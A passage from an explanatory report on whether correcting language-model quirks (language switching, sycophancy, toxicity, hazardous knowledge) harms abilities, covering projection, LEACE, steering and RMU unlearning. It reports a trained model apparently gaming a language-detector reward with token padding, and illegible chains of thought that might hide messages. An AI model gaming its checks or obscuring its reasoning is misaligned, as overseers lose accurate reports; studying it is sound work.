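| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |

The model solved more of the harder problems than of the easier ones. Shafique and Marchisio attribute this to its shift towards a language it handles better. They did not control the language directly, and the two levels contain different problems, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a ban on certain tokens. But harder problems normally lower accuracy, and in Swahili it rose nearly eightfold. A developer who made this model reason in Swahili would probably lose most of its mathematical ability in that language.

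Using several languages may also help a model while it is learning, then become unnecessary. Wu and colleagues trained a model on groups of five attempts at each question, one in a language of the model's choice and four in languages picked at random. It averaged 70.6 per cent across four English tests, against 66.8 per cent for a model trained only on English attempts. By the end of training, however, it reasoned almost entirely in English, with an occasional term from the language of the question. Blocking other languages in the finished model might therefore do little harm, although blocking them from the start would have removed the benefit. English scores did begin to fall when training continued long after the switch to English, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the loss of variety was the cause.

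### Training a model to keep to the user's language

Constrained decoding shows what a finished model loses immediately when the quirk is blocked. A developer would more often train the quirk out, and the model could learn to work without it during that training.

Zhang and colleagues report that this can improve consistency and accuracy together. Their system, M-Thinker, uses a much stricter reward than DeepSeek's. If a language detector finds any language other than the user's in the working or the answer, the attempt receives −1, even if the answer is correct. Otherwise the reward is

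R = R_accuracy × (1 + R_alignment)

R_accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the intermediate results match those in a correct English solution by the same model, as judged by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. The purpose is to carry the smaller model's skill in English over to the other languages.

After two rounds of training, the 7-billion-parameter version kept to the user's language in 99.4 per cent of cases in the five training languages, up from 8.3 per cent. Its accuracy rose from 58.6 to 61.8 per cent, and the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 34.8 to 42.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method almost overcomes the trade-off between language consistency and accuracy.

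That conclusion depends on comparing the trained models with their starting points. Reinforcement learning would have improved their mathematics anyway, so the effect of the consistency reward is the difference between training with it and training without it. The paper includes this comparison for the smaller model after one round. Across ten languages, accuracy was 39.9 per cent with the reward and 50.5 per cent without it. The gap was wider in the five training languages, at 35.6 against 50.2 per cent. M-Thinker improved on the model it started from, but by much less than it could have without the correction.

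Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, compared several ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model. The first rewarded only correct answers. The second also gave a bonus of 0.1 when the whole response was in the right language. The third was their own copy of M-Thinker. The fourth was their own method, PCS, which introduces the new language gradually. PCS first fine-tunes the model on English reasoning in which 30 per cent of the steps have been translated. It then gives a small bonus to correct answers if enough of their steps are in the user's language. The required share starts at 10 per cent and rises, up to 95 per cent, whenever nine in ten correct answers meet it.

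The table shows results on a set of competition and textbook problems. The consistency and accuracy figures are averages over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

| Training | Steps in the user's language | Accuracy | Accuracy on English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 7.3% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Bonus for consistency | 98.2% | 31.8% | 39.8% |
| Copy of M-Thinker | 93.6% | 38.8% | 45.4% |
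| PCS | 97.6% | 38.3% | 45.0% |

The simple bonus lowered accuracy by about 8 points, while PCS achieved nearly the same consistency and lowered it by less than 2. When Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the gradual schedule and rewarded every increase in consistency from the start, the model changed language quickly. But it was less accurate than the PCS model throughout training, and only slightly better than the model with the simple bonus. Most of the 8-point loss therefore came from how the developers applied the correction, and this report defines that part as collateral damage.

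The last column supports this reading. The simple bonus lowered accuracy by 6.3 points even on English questions, which a model can answer without switching languages, so a ban on switching should not hurt it there. A possible reason is that the model trained only for correct answers had drifted into English and so practised reasoning in English on every question, while the others spent their training on other languages.

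Even PCS did not remove the whole loss. In Korean, its accuracy was 33.8 per cent, against 38.8 per cent for the model trained only for correct answers. The gap may reflect a real dependence on English, or longer training might close it. The study used no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain in a larger one.

### Satisfying the detector

The copy of M-Thinker looks as good as PCS in the table, but Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that much of its apparent consistency isn't real. When they read its chains of thought, they often found poor text in the user's language mixed with many English and Chinese words. For example, a chain of thought might contain just enough Thai for the detector to label it as Thai. They think the model had learned to earn the alignment reward with its stronger languages and to add enough of the user's language to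 avoid the penalty.

They supported the charge by raising the standard for a consistent answer. When 80 per cent of a correct answer's steps had to be in the user's language, M-Thinker scored 38.2 per cent and PCS 37.9. When 95 per cent had to be, M-Thinker fell to 22.9 per cent and PCS only to 34.3.

The charge applies to a copy the researchers built on a different base model, so it doesn't prove that the original M-Thinker behaves the same way. The comparison also favours PCS, which was trained on a step-by-step measure of consistency much like the one used to test it. But Zhang and colleagues measured the near-perfect consistency they report with the same language-detection software that supplied the reward during training, and a model can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. To settle the matter, someone would need to read the original model's workings or test them with an independent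 detector.

If the criticism also applies to the original, M-Thinker's accuracy is weak evidence of how much removing the quirk would harm performance, because the training only partly removed it. A correction that seems harmless may have left in place the behaviour that the ability depended on.

### Garbled reasoning

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models and found that many of them, though not Claude, produced stretches of reasoning that neither people nor other models could easily understand, even though their final answers were readable. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions.

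To test whether the garbled text contributed to the answers, Jose removed it and made a model answer from the legible text alone. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent, a much larger loss than banning English caused on MATH500. On its face, this is strong evidence that correct answers depended on the garbled text.

The objection to this experiment is that the text left after the cuts was unfamiliar to the model. A reasoning model learns to answer after its own unbroken reasoning. After the cuts, it has to continue from fragments that don't join up, and it might fail for that reason even if the missing passages were meaningless. As the massive activations showed, deleting a part is a different test from replacing what it does. A fairer experiment would also cut equal amounts of legible text from other reasoning traces, to measure how much harm the gaps do by themselves. Another would replace each garbled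 passage with neutral filler of the same length.

Jose's own results give some reason to doubt that garbled text helps a model think. When models answered the same question many times, the less legible attempts were no more likely to be correct. Useless text could survive training with GRPO because the algorithm reinforces everything in a successful attempt. Jose mentions this possibility, as well as the possibilities that the text contains hidden messages or is an accident of training.

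A rerun of the R1 experiment then raised a more basic problem. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so many companies run the model on their own computers and sell access to it. The rerun used a different provider from Jose's, and R1's reasoning was far more legible and its answers more accurate. Jose conceded the point about R1.

Nominally identical models can differ in this way because each provider chooses its own software and how precisely to store the weights. Shafique and Marchisio measured how lower precision affects the language of the reasoning. With one method of storing weights in 4 bits, a model derived from R1 kept to the requested language 5.4 percentage points less often on average, while OLMo-3-7B-Think kept to it 4.3 points more often. These results confirm that the way a company runs a model can change its chain of thought with no further training, though they don't identify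 the fault in Jose's original set-up.

The rerun shows that R1 can answer well without garbled reasoning. It can't show that the garbling caused the lower accuracy, because a faulty set-up could have damaged the reasoning and the answers separately. It also doesn't show what garbled passages do when they are present, which the deletion test was meant to find out. Still, the natural correction for R1 was to run the model properly, and that improved its accuracy. The deletion test's 53 per cent fall remains weak evidence that the garbled passages were needed until someone repeats the test with a control for the damage done by cutting text.

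## When a quirk and an ability share the same parts of a network

When a quirk and an ability share parts of a network, as the dots and the addition might in the invoice example, how much correcting the quirk harms the ability depends partly on geometry.

### Why features overlap

Suppose a layer of a network produces 4,000 numbers for each token. These numbers locate a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in this space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. If all the features' directions were at right angles to each other, a developer could delete one feature without affecting the rest. But a 4,000-dimensional space has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, some directions must overlap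 once features outnumber dimensions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this arrangement superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They studied it in tiny networks that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the points of a pentagon.

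When features overlap, activating one makes others appear slightly active too, an effect called interference. If features are rarely active together, the interference is small enough for the next step of the computation to filter most of it out. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

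### The cost of deleting a direction

Let a be the direction of an ability and q the direction of a quirk, both with length 1. To delete the quirk, a developer subtracts from the activations whatever lies along q. This turns the ability's direction into

a′ = a − (a·q)q

The dot product a·q comes from multiplying the matching coordinates of a and q and adding up the results. For directions of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which we can call c. The squared length of what remains is

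|a′|² = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

The ability therefore loses a fraction c² of its squared length, which is 9 per cent at a cosine of 0.3 and 64 per cent at 0.8. If a later layer measures the ability along the old direction a, its reading falls by the same fraction, because a·a′ also equals 1 − c².

In the pentagon, the cosine between neighbouring features is about 0.31, and between features further apart it is about −0.81. Deleting one feature would remove about 10 per cent of each neighbour and about 65 per cent of each of the other two. If two features point in opposite directions, deleting one would delete the other entirely. But in a large space, most pairs of features could be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/4,000, so deleting one would remove about 0.025 per cent of the other. A serious loss requires the quirk and the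 ability to lie much closer together than they would by chance.

This model leaves out what the rest of the network does with the activations. Normalisation may rescale a weakened signal and repair the damage, or the signal may fall below a threshold and have no effect. Deleting the quirk also removes the interference it caused, which could improve the ability. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, so no single cosine describes their overlap.

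A low cosine between two directions doesn't rule out a connection either. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, by pushing the activations of two models towards roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best role directions had a low cosine with a direction made specifically to reduce sycophancy, but they reduced it 68 per cent as much as that direction in one model and 98 per cent as much in the other. Directions that are far apart can evidently affect the same behaviour further along in the network.

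### The same overlap during training

Fine-tuning changes weights instead of activations, but a similar calculation applies. Let L_A be the ability's loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse at the task, and let L_Q be a loss that rises as the quirk gets stronger. The gradient of a loss lists how fast it rises as each weight increases. If g_A and g_Q are the two gradients, a training step of size s against the quirk changes the weights by −s g_Q. For a small step, we can treat the ability's loss as a straight line:

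change in L_A ≈ g_A · (−s g_Q) = −s (g_A · g_Q)

When the dot product is positive, removing the quirk also improves the ability. When it is negative, the ability gets worse.

Suppose a network has only two weights. The gradient of the ability's loss is g_A = (1, 0), the gradient of the quirk's loss is g_Q = (−0.6, 0.8), and the correction moves the weights against g_Q with step size s = 0.1. The dot product of the two gradients is −0.6, so the correction raises the ability's loss by 0.06. It lowers the quirk's loss by 0.1, because g_Q has length 1.

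The developer can avoid this conflict by removing the part of g_Q that lies along g_A, which is called projection. That leaves (0, 0.8), so the step changes the weights by (0, −0.08). To a first-order, or straight-line, approximation, the ability's loss stays the same. But the quirk's loss falls by only 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, which is 36 per cent less than it would without projection. That percentage is again the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions.

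If the gradients are exactly opposed, with g_Q = (−1, 0), projection leaves nothing to train on, and any small step that weakens the quirk will worsen the ability. An ability that depends on its quirk might produce this pattern, but so might two unrelated behaviours that happen to require opposite changes to the same weights. Projection also leaves nothing if the gradients point the same way, even though training to weaken the quirk would have helped the ability.

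The approximation can miss harm to an ability that the model has already learned as well as it can. The ability's gradient is then close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no harm from a step in any direction. Real steps can still do harm because the loss curves upwards on either side of its minimum, and small increases can add up over hundreds of steps.

### Removing the conflict from safety training

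Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used projection to train models to refuse harmful requests. Their starting models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and their training data were 10,000 safety examples with refusals as the desired answers. To decide what to protect, they computed one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones. They then removed both from every safety gradient g:

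g̃ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the two protected gradients. Gradients change as the weights change, so the researchers recomputed them every 30 steps during fine-tuning and every five steps during direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The table shows the results of fine-tuning followed by DPO. The first two score columns measure safety by how often the model refused toxic requests and how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The other score columns measure general abilities.

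| Model | Refuses toxic requests | Resists jailbreaks | Follows instructions | Short factual questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 15.8% | 56.6% | 67.3% | 1.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama, ordinary training | 59.4% | 99.9% | 43.3% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama, with projection | 45.8% | 94.5% | 57.7% | 3.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen, before training | 16.0% | 44.8% | 64.3% | 3.3% | 73.5% |
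| Qwen, ordinary training | 65.8% | 95.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen, with projection | 63.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 3.0% | 70.6% |

Projection helped most clearly with following instructions, recovering about 60 per cent of Llama's loss and nearly all of Qwen's. But it also weakened the correction in Llama, as the two-weight example would suggest. Qwen's safety scores hardly changed, but its general knowledge fell slightly further.

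The paper's headline figure, the average gain over the starting model, is harder to interpret. It rose from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent for Qwen and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent for Llama. The figure averages the percentage changes on ten tests, and the starting models scored only 3.3 and 1.9 per cent on the short factual questions, so a tiny change in that score has a large effect on the average. That test accounts for about 7.5 points of Qwen's 8.8-point rise and nearly 16 points for Llama, more than its entire 13.2-point rise. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

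The evidence is mixed on whether projection worked because it protected the right directions. In an experiment with DPO on Qwen, ordinary training reduced the score on factual questions from 3.33 to 1.57 per cent. Protecting only the helpfulness gradient raised it to 1.94 per cent, while protecting only the truthfulness gradient raised it to 3.17, which fits the theory. But when the researchers protected a gradient from 200 mathematics problems during fine-tuning, the factual score rose from 0.79 to 3.44 per cent, about as much as with the truthful examples, even though mathematics problems have little to do with recalling facts. Perhaps both sets protected a general readiness to commit to an answer, which training on refusals had weakened. If so, some of the knowledge that seemed lost was only suppressed.

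The protection also faded quickly unless the gradients were refreshed. When the researchers computed them only once, the factual score after DPO was 1.50 per cent, no better than without projection. Because the gradients must be refreshed, fine-tuning took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes without projection. Fine-tuning with 10,000 general examples mixed into the training data, a common alternative, took over four hours. The researchers do not claim that conflicting gradients explain the whole alignment tax, the general performance that models lose through safety training, and they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

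### Erasing a concept from the activations

A developer can also leave the weights alone and edit the activations as the model runs. Deleting a whole direction is often more than the job requires, because the activations along it may carry other information too. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for the smallest edit that hides a concept from every linear classifier. (A linear classifier makes its decision from a weighted sum of the activations.) The paper proves that such classifiers can do no better than guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. The edit is

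r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations and μ is its average. W rescales and mixes the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses W.

For example, suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Only the first correlates with the concept. Deleting the first activation sets it to 0, an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second activation, which is the best estimate of the first from information unrelated to the concept. This hides the concept just as well as deletion, with an average squared change of 0.36. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that LEACE reduces to plain deletion when the activations average zero, are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

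In the first test of LEACE, researchers removed gender from the activations that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that used these activations to predict each person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, while the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The small loss of accuracy may reflect dependence rather than shared parts, because some professions employ more women than others and the classifier could have used gender as a clue. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent, but the gap widened to 0.158.

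A harsher test removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. The table gives the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an older method that erases the same information but doesn't adjust for correlations between activations.

| Erased from every layer | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B | Pythia-12B |
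|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech, with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

Erasing as many random directions as LEACE removed had almost no effect. This is consistent with the cosine calculation, by which erasing 17 random directions out of 4,000 would remove about 0.4 per cent of an average feature's squared length. The models therefore relied on the particular directions that carried information about parts of speech.

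The difference in harm between LEACE and SAL measures collateral damage, because both remove the same linear information. In LLaMA-7B, SAL, the cruder method, did about two and a half times as much harm as LEACE. An experimenter who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on part-of-speech information. LEACE may also cause collateral damage. After LEACE erasure, Pythia-12B predicted text worse than a simple count of word frequencies, which scores 2.66.

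Grammar is not much like a quirk, and the paper acknowledges that the method still needs testing on much narrower concepts. LEACE also hides a concept only from linear classifiers, so later layers of the network might still recover it nonlinearly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant for concepts that overlap with a known ability, called SPLINCE, which also preserves the correlation between the activations and a chosen task. Like gradient projection, SPLINCE can protect only an ability that the developer has thought to specify.

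### Steering a trait during training or afterwards

Persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply the idea of directions to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated process can build one from a written description of a trait. The process collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, then subtracts one average from the other to get a vector v. A developer can then steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations h:

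h′ = h + αv

A negative α suppresses the trait, but it shifts the activations by the same amount whether or not the trait was present, so too large a shift could itself make the model worse.

The alternative is preventative steering, which *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes as adding the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removing it before deployment. For example, the training data might contain useful medical advice in a sycophantic tone. If the vector already supplies the sycophancy, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

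Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, who helped invent persona vectors, recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues point out in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) that tests of this advice had measured only the models' capabilities. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination (stating made-up facts), using different strengths of preventative steering. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across these strengths, which supports Chen and Arditi's claim.

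Refusals changed much more than hallucination, the trait the vector was built to control. The researchers sent the models harmful requests. Without steering, the versions trained on hallucinations complied with 61.0 per cent of the requests in Llama-3.1-8B, 72.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 91.2 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. At the strongest steering setting, these figures fell to 22.0, 4.4 and 6.3 per cent, but all three models still scored at least 70 per cent for hallucination.

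Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal, in which case sharing parts of the network had a welcome side effect. But the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal by themselves. Without steering, Llama complied with 61 per cent of harmful requests after training on hallucinations and only 8 per cent after training on sycophancy. The steering may simply have reduced the effect of the hallucination data on the weights. Steering with the sycophancy vector produced smaller, inconsistent changes. Llama's compliance rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent on one test and fell on another. Each result comes from a single training run.

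Their experiments don't show whether steering during training is better than steering afterwards. They tested steering afterwards only on the original models, which had much less of either trait to remove, and didn't measure its effect on MMLU. It brought the traits below 6 per cent and usually left the text coherent, but when they steered Llama away from hallucination, its coherence score fell to 40 per cent. Removing several quirks at once is probably harder. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that text becomes less coherent as developers combine more vectors, whichever method they use.

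### Tuning a few attention heads

If a quirk arises in a small part of the network, a developer might fine-tune only that part. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, tried this on models that abandoned correct answers when a user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" To find the attention heads responsible, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output for a prompt in which the user agreed, and measured how much less likely the model was to begin its reply with an apology. Only about 4 per cent of the heads made a noticeable difference. When the researchers disabled these heads in Llama-2-13B by fixing their outputs at average values, the model apologised 18 per cent of the time instead of 100 per cent.

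They then fine-tuned only the 64 most important heads. The table compares this with other ways of training the same model. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights throughout the network. DARE takes the fully fine-tuned model, undoes a random 98.7 per cent of the changes to its weights, and enlarges the remaining changes to compensate.

| Llama-2-13B | Keeps correct answers when challenged | Reasoning questions | School mathematics |
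|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% | 64.2% | 33.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.1% | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| 64 chosen heads | 86.7% | 65.3% | 35.5% |
| LoRA | 79.7% | 66.0% | 37.9% |
| DARE | 84.3% | 61.0% | 26.9% |

Full fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematics, while tuning the chosen heads removed at least as much sycophancy without this harm. The loss was therefore a side effect of full fine-tuning, and the model's mathematical ability did not depend on its sycophancy.

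But the experiment gives less support to the idea that the developer must find the right heads. LoRA preserved general abilities slightly better without identifying any particular heads. After 64 randomly chosen heads were tuned, the models kept 74 per cent of their correct answers on average, and their first answers were a little more accurate than after tuning the selected heads. Changing few weights was not enough to protect mathematical ability either, since DARE changed as few as head-tuning did and lost nearly as much of that ability as full fine-tuning. The form and overall effect of the changes seem to have mattered more than their number or precise location.

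In one of the paper's largest losses, Mistral-7B's score on the reasoning questions fell from 65.8 to 8.2 per cent after full fine-tuning. These are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The model had probably stopped giving its answers in a form that the marking software could read, so the low score is weak evidence that its reasoning got worse.

Later work casts doubt on how far the method generalises. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, applied it to two Gemma-2 models and tested whether they echoed the user's opinions on language technology, politics and philosophy. The method made almost no difference. In the larger model, the rate of sycophantic answers on philosophy went from 98.7 to 99.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues had found only small improvements on the same three sets of questions. Echoing an opinion may be a different quirk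 from giving way when challenged. However, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that three kinds of sycophancy use a largely overlapping set of heads, so the explanation can't be as simple as a separate set of heads for each kind.

O'Brien and colleagues instead tuned about 3 per cent of the neurons. In the smaller model, sycophantic answers fell from about 90 to 50 per cent on questions about language technology and philosophy, but rose from 50 to 80 per cent on politics. A model choosing at random between a sycophantic and a neutral answer would also score 50 per cent. The paper reports no tests of general ability, so it is impossible to tell whether the model had become more independent or just worse at distinguishing the answers.

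Attention heads may still be a safer place to intervene than other parts of the network. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steered Llama 3.2 without fine-tuning it. When the model's first answers were challenged, steering a few heads raised its accuracy from 37.2 to 49.3 per cent, and first-answer accuracy stayed almost unchanged. Steering four of its MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers, reduced first-answer accuracy from 51.8 to 41.5 per cent. But instructing the model to stay truthful worked nearly as well as steering the heads, with 48.2 per cent accuracy after a challenge, and raised first-answer accuracy to 58.5 per cent.

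## Removing knowledge from a model and what goes with it

Besides changing how a model behaves, developers sometimes want to remove some of what it knows, such as facts that would help somebody make a virus more infectious. Such knowledge fits the definition of a quirk, even though it isn't odd, because it is a lasting trait that the developers don't want. The difficulty is that a doctor needs many of the same facts about viruses as a bioterrorist.

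### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge the developer wants to remove. The retain set contains ordinary text and represents everything the developer wants to keep. Each set has its own loss, and training lowers a weighted sum of the two losses.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a test of hazardous knowledge together with a method for removing it. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* calls the method RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give its loss, which in simplified notation is

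L = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget = E_forget |a′ − c u|²

L_retain = E_retain |a′ − a|²

Here a′ is the list of activations that the model being trained produces for a token at a chosen layer, and a is the original model's list. E is an average over the forget set or the retain set, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The vector u is random and has length 1, and c is a large number. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains that the developer draws u before training and keeps it fixed.

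Suppose the layer had only two activations and the target c u were (12, 16). A forget-set token with activations (3, 1) would have a loss of 9² + 15² = 306. Training would push its activations, and those of every other forget-set token, towards (12, 16), leaving later layers little information to distinguish the tokens. A retain-set token starts with a loss of zero, and any change in its activations raises the loss.

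In an example from *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), the 34-billion-parameter model Yi responded to a hazardous question with incoherent text after unlearning with RMU, but answered an unrelated question fluently.

Problems arise when harmless text produces activations similar to those of hazardous text. A weight change that alters the activations for one will tend to alter them for the other, and the retain term limits this only for the kinds of text in the retain set.

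### Losses in neighbouring subjects

The WMDP test consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that come close to dangerous knowledge without revealing the most sensitive details. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

Li, Pan and colleagues reported detailed results for CUT, an earlier variant of RMU with the same two terms but a less arbitrary target. They subtracted the model's activations for a prompt such as "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for the same prompt with "a novice" instead, then pushed the activations on hazardous text in the resulting direction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after CUT. The last five rows come from MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

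| Questions | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after | Yi-34B, before | Yi-34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
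| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Zephyr lost only 1.5 points on MMLU as a whole, but its virology score fell to the level of guessing. If MMLU's 57 subjects all counted equally, a loss of 29.5 points in one would lower the average by about half a point, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily miss it.

RMU itself has a similar effect on the averages. When *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated the experiment on Zephyr, RMU lowered the average score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity from 54.7 to 28.4 per cent and the MMLU score from 58.5 to 56.9.

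Li, Pan and colleagues trace the losses in virology and computer security to their retain set, which was general text from Wikipedia and so did nothing specific to preserve introductory virology. If so, the losses are a side effect that a better retain set would prevent. But the researchers had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing for this purpose, and CUT worked better without them. Because these texts were so similar to the forget set, training on them tended to make the model relearn what the forget term was removing. The researchers had screened the biology texts for hazardous topics, so this suggests that harmless and hazardous knowledge of a subject share parts of the network.

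They also used CUT to remove whole school and university subjects from Zephyr. Removing law lowered its law score from 56.7 to 22.9 per cent. It also lowered the score for jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, from 71.3 to 32.4. Removing economics lowered econometrics from 45.6 to 36.8, but removing physics lowered mathematics only from 34.6 to 33.5.

Physics relies on mathematics, so knowledge can evidently be removed without removing the skills it uses. Law and jurisprudence share much of their material and vocabulary, and that overlap probably matters more than whether one subject relies on the other. The mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zephyr started less than 10 points above guessing and its score had little room to fall.

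### Newer measurements of the damage

Later researchers have looked for losses that a standard test would miss. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and very badly afterwards. After one unlearning method, a model asked how to tell if a mushroom is edible repeated the word "here" over and over. A model treated with RMU failed on a question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. These examples were selected, so they show that such gaps exist but not that they are common.

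*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found that models treated with RMU and similar methods could misbehave when a harmless question contained just one word from the forget set. We would expect this if the training had taught the models to scramble their activations whenever certain words appeared.

Some of this damage is avoidable. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that left two models with less hazardous knowledge and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU did, so at least part of RMU's average loss comes from how it removes knowledge. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random target vector with one that represents truthfulness, the models became more truthful as they lost the hazardous knowledge.

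A correction can also look harmless because it had no effect. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) sorts the outcomes of unlearning into four classes: no effect, partly confined to the target, mostly collateral damage, and destructive throughout. In one set of tests, the unlearning method RMU had no effect on any of three models. In another, an adaptive version of RMU caused mostly collateral damage.

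### Dangerous facts and toxic language

Atil and colleagues argue that developers should not use one unlearning objective for everything. A model retrieves a dangerous fact when a question requires it, whereas toxicity is a tendency to write abuse in many contexts. They tried an objective designed for dangerous knowledge on toxic language, and it reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent.

They then designed another objective. At each of several layers, they trained a linear classifier to tell toxic from harmless text, which gave them a toxicity direction for that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for different layers mostly had cosines below 0.5, so no single direction could represent toxicity throughout the network. The new forget term was

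L_forget = E_toxic [ Σᵢ (hᵢ · vᵢ)² ]

where hᵢ is the list of activations for the last token at layer i and vᵢ is that layer's toxicity direction. The loss reaches zero when the activations have no component along any of these directions, and it leaves everything else about them free. RMU's forget term, by contrast, replaces the whole list. With nine layers, the new objective reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent, depending on the model, with a limited loss of general knowledge.

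In this comparison, the new objective both uses a different formula and acts on more layers. When the researchers applied it to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed close to its original level, so much of the advantage may come from the number of layers. They do not report using the multi-layer objective on dangerous knowledge, so it might also work there.

To remove dangerous knowledge, the researchers modified RMU to control the direction of the activations but not their size, and to adjust α automatically during training. They scored each result by multiplying how well the model forgot the dangerous knowledge by how much general knowledge it kept, after correcting both for guessing, so higher scores are better.

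| Dangerous knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| RMU | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Modified RMU | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

RMU clearly improved the score only on Mistral, the model from which Zephyr was made. The original success may therefore be weak evidence about other models, although better settings might have helped. The modified method gave the best result on one model, but its score of 0.00 on Llama most likely means that Llama's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

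### Leaving the text out of training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can keep hazardous text out of the training data. The developer then doesn't have to disentangle the hazardous knowledge later, and that knowledge is also harder to restore.

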